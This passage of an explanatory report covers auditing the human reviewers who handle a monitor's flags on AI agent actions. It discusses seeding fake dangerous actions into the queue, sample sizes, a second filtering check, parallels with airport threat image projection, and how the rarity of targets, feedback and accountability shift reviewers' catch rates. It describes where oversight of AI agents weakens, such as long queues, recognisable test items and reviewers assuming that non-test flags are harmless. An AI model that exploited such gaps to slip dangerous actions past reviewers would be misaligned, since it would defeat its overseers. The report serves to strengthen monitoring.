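The company therefore needs 82 flags at each level, or 164 altogether. To detect a smaller difference, such as 80% versus 70%, it would need about 294 at each level.

The formula treats every decision as independent, but one careless reviewer may miss ten seeded flags for the same reason. Hossain and colleagues warn that ignoring this dependence makes results look more precise than they are. Giving every reviewer flags from both levels helps, because a person's general strictness then affects both catch rates. Spreading the flags over many reviewers helps too.

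### Testing a shorter queue

Seeded flags can also show how much a long queue matters. With 10,000 agent actions a day and the monitor from the running example, reviewers get about 209 flags, of which nine are real. At five minutes each, the flags take over 17 hours to review. Suppose a second automated check keeps 90% of the real flags and 10% of the false ones.

| | Monitor alone | With the second check |
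| --- | --- | --- |
| Flags a day | 209 | 28 |
| Real dangers among them | 9 | 8.1 |
| Share of flags that are real | 4.3% | 29% |
| Review time | 17 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Real flags that reviewers uphold (assumed) | 50% | 90% |
| Real dangers stopped | 4.5 | 7.3 |

The second check filters out about one real danger a day, but reviewers stop nearly three more than they would without it. That result depends entirely on the assumed rates of 50% and 90%, which don't come from any study. If reviewers uphold half of the real flags in the long queue, they must uphold more than 56% in the short one for the second check to increase the number of dangers stopped. If they do no better with fewer flags, the company saves 15 hours of work a day but stops fewer dangers.

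The company can test the assumption by switching the second check on in randomly chosen weeks and comparing catch rates on seeded flags with the check on and off. Comparing busy days with quiet ones would be less reliable, because busy days may also bring harder cases. The seeded flags should enter the queue after the second check, which would otherwise remove some of them. If the catch rates are as far apart as 50% and 90%, about 20 dangerous seeded flags under each condition should be enough to detect the difference.

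The company can collect data faster from the long queue. Six seeded dangers a day would be about 3% of the flags there, and the company would have the 164 it needs in four weeks. One a day would be a similar share of the short queue, but collecting 164 would take more than five months.

### Lessons from airport screening

Many airports have used a similar test for years. *Threat image projection* adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports a threat, the system shows whether it was fake. If it was, the screener has to examine the bag again without the fake item. In the European Union, screeners who miss too many of these images must take extra training.

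*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues) analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The fake threats appeared in 2.9% of bags. The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items hidden in their luggage. Screeners who did better on the fake images were more likely to find the real items, so the tests are a useful measure of performance.

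Yet the fake images made screeners look better than they were. Screeners found 79% of the smuggled items but scored higher on the fake images, with averages approaching 90% in later years. Those scores rose over the four years, perhaps because the screeners improved, but perhaps also because they had seen the same images before. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easy images when the average gets close to 90%.

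The researchers also found that it takes about 100 images to measure one screener with a reliability of 0.7. At that level, 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people and the rest is chance. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for anyone, which took between 159 and 324 images per person, depending on the half-year. A company with 164 seeded flags spread over a dozen developers can judge the team, but it shouldn't use the results in anyone's performance review.

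Some fake threats are easy to recognise. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 test images. About a third showed something unrealistic, such as a gun that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or one lying on top of a small purse, an implausible hiding place. The unrealistic share was 65% for loose items in a tray but only 8% for bags. Reviewers could likewise recognise a seeded command by an odd file name, or because the agent never asks about it again, and may then learn to spot tests instead of dangers.

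Buser and colleagues mention a worse possibility, which is that if the only threats screeners ever see are fake images, they may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains none. A developer who has only ever caught seeded dangers could likewise assume that any flag that isn't a test is harmless. Airports can counter this by hiding real items in luggage, and a company could occasionally stage a full exercise.

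Unlike airport screeners, who search every bag themselves, safety reviewers see only the cases a monitor has flagged. The lessons about realism and scoring should still apply, because real danger is rare in the cases both groups judge.

### How seeded flags change behaviour

Seeded dangers make danger look more common than it is. Adding six a day to the long queue raises the share of flags that are dangerous from 4.3% to 7.0%. Adding one a day would raise it only to 4.8%, but the test would take as long as it does in the short queue.

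People respond to how often they find what they are looking for. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched images for rare or common targets. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before they reported one, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other things didn't reliably change. (Small studies reported larger shifts, so selective publication may have exaggerated the average.)

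Adding seeded dangers should therefore make reviewers uphold more flags of both kinds. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, found this pattern when they added test images to a simulated cancer search, raising the frequency of targets from 4% to 44%. People found more of the targets but also raised more false alarms, even though they knew why the extra images were there. The study found no convincing evidence that they got better at telling targets from non-targets.

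Short bursts of common targets may do more for professionals. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which airport screeners got better at spotting threats while checking a set of bags with many of them, and the improvement continued when threats became rare again. Chen and Howe report that such effects wear off within a few dozen searches. They also describe an experiment in which frequent water bottles didn't help people find rare guns. A company that seeds only deletions may likewise keep its reviewers alert to deletions but not to leaked passwords.

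Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every decision whether they were right made them even more reluctant to report rare targets, probably because it kept confirming that no target was present. Giving feedback only on seeded dangers would probably have the opposite effect, because it would remind reviewers that dangers occur. A weekly summary might influence them less, but the evidence on delayed feedback comes from a single publication.

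Finally, the test can make reviewers feel accountable. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* cites evidence that people who know they are being watched change how much evidence they demand in order to avoid mistakes. Keeping the tests secret would reduce this effect, but reviewers who discovered them might feel deceived. A reasonable compromise is to tell reviewers that seeded flags exist but not when they will appear. *Known Good, Known Bad* also recommends comparing ordinary conditions with an announced audit, which would show how much of the catch rate depends on reviewers knowing they are being watched.

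### Reading the results

Each of the four views predicts a different pattern.

| View | What the log should show | What to change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High stakes turn people away from the machine | Reviewers override more seeded flags at high stakes, both dangerous and harmless | Use hard stops for actions that are almost never legitimate, and require a colleague's agreement for other serious overrides |
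| High stakes make people check | At high stakes, reviewers open the console more often, catch more dangers and stop fewer harmless actions | Let reviewers keep the override, and give them more time and better ways to check |
| People choose what they can defend | Overrides of both kinds fall in weeks when managers ask about missed dangers and rise before a release, whatever the stakes | Bring blame into line with the losses, and ask reviewers what they checked |
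| Too many weak flags matter more | The catch rate falls in long-queue weeks at both levels of stakes and recovers in short ones | Add a second automated check or improve the monitor |

To test the third view, the company needs to vary what managers ask about. For example, in randomly chosen weeks a senior engineer could discuss every missed danger with the person who approved it. Waiting for a real accident would be a poor test, because an accident also reminds everyone how much is at stake.

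Some results won't match any row. If reviewers uphold more flags of both kinds at high stakes without doing more checking, they have become more cautious. That may be sensible, since a larger loss from a missed danger lowers the override threshold. If they miss more dangers on live systems but treat harmless flags as before, they probably find those systems harder to inspect. In that case, a clearer display is worth trying before a hard stop.

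More than one pattern will probably appear at once. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that both rewards and frequency affected how well people found targets, but frequency had the stronger effect when the two conflicted. The company may want to know whether a long queue weakens its reviewers' response to high stakes, as well as whether each matters separately. To detect a 20-point change in that response, it would need about 160 dangerous seeded flags in each of the four combinations of stakes and queue length, or roughly 650 in all.
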